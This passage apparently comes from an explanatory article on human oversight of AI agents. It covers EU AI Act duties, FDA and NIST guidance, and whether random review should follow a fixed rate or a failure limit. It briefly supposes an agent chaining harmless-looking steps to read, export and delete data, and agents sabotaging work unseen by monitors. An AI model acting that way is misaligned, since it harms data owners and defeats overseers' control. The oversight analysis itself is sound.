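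Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to address any such feedback loops that remain. The refund agent's lopsided reviews of electronics and clothing are an example of such a loop. The article doesn't specify how to break these loops, and random review is one possible method.

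Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan proportionate to the system's risks. A provider could include ongoing human review of a random share of cases in that plan, but the article does not require this.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to the high-risk uses it lists from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so operators should check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

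Some people read Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring a decision on every action. *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 forum post that promotes an open-source tool, acknowledges that the Act prescribes no technical design for oversight, but argues that tests of a model can't cover what an agent does with its tools. For example, an agent might read data, export it and delete the original, and each step could look harmless by itself. The post therefore calls for software that permits each consequential action, refuses it or refers it to a person, and records the reason.

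In the discussion below the post, Remy Wehrung objects that regulators don't supervise banks by reading every employee's keystrokes. Wehrung would rather ask why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post, replies that banks score every transaction by computer and send only a small fraction to people. That answers the worry about cost, but as usual with such screening, people would see only the actions that the software scored as risky. An operator could at least draw a random sample from the log of every decision.

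#### American guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve many medical devices before sale, and a change to an approved device can require a new application. For devices that use AI, manufacturers can avoid repeated applications by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance on these plans, finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
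- a protocol for making and testing them, including how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the system and decide whether the new version is good enough
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without asking again. The manufacturer tests each new version against criteria set in advance, so that the test results don't become outdated. The guidance is not binding, and it does not recommend what share of the device's everyday outputs people should review.

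The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which calls for monitoring systems in use and planning how to respond to incidents. Its 2026 report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* describes unsolved problems in such monitoring. Neither document sets a review rate.

Fixed numbers for review appear mostly in narrower documents. For its pilots, Utah agreed on numbers of patients with each company, and Doctronic's pilot has a percentage. Court orders set sample sizes, but only for a single lawsuit.

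### Arguments over a fixed rate

An inspector can check a fixed rate, such as "10%, drawn at random", by comparing two numbers in a log, but has to argue about what oversight "commensurate with the risks" means. A fixed rate also protects review from commercial pressure. Operators may be tempted to save money by cutting random review of safe-looking actions because it rarely finds anything, and those who stop won't see the failures that result. The long gap in random tax audits in the United States suggests that even a government agency can find random checks hard to defend.

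However, the cost model for random review showed that no single percentage suits every operator. Suppose a rule required random review of 0.2% of actions.

| Operator | Actions per week | Reviews the rule requires | Highest failure rate after a clean week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shop | 10,000 | 20 | 14% |
| The retailer | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| A company with 50 million agent transcripts | 50,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.003% |

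The small shop would learn almost nothing, while the large company would have to read 2,000 times as many transcripts as people at Anthropic do. The large company might need that much review if a single transcript could contain serious sabotage, but a rule based on volume alone would require just as much even if its agents only sorted photographs.

An operator could also meet a required percentage without much scrutiny. It could hire people to approve cases in a few seconds each, or pick easy cases if the rule didn't require a random sample. It could also change what counts as an action. A transcript in which an agent runs 200 commands might count as one item or as 200, and a reviewer who reads 0.2% of the commands might read none of them in context.

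A regulator could instead limit the rate of unnoticed failures. It might require an operator to show every three months, with 95% confidence, that no more than 0.1% of unflagged actions are failures. With perfect reviewers and no failures in the sample, that takes about 3,000 random reviews, whatever the operator's size. This is about 2.3% of a quarter's actions for the small shop, and a tiny share for the company with 50 million transcripts a week. But at that company, a 0.1% failure rate would still mean 50,000 bad transcripts a week, so the regulator would have to set a stricter limit where more is at stake.

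Such a rule is harder to enforce than a percentage because it depends on how many failures reviewers miss. It also needs an agreed definition of failure, which is easier to reach for refunds than for research by an AI agent. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how often reviewers miss planted flaws, which would help to estimate how many real failures they miss. They also propose that AI companies report how long it takes from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a review, and from the review to a fix. A government could treat a sudden rise in the total as a warning that reviewers were overwhelmed. But these times cover only actions that a monitor flags, so a company could report short times while missing most of its failures.
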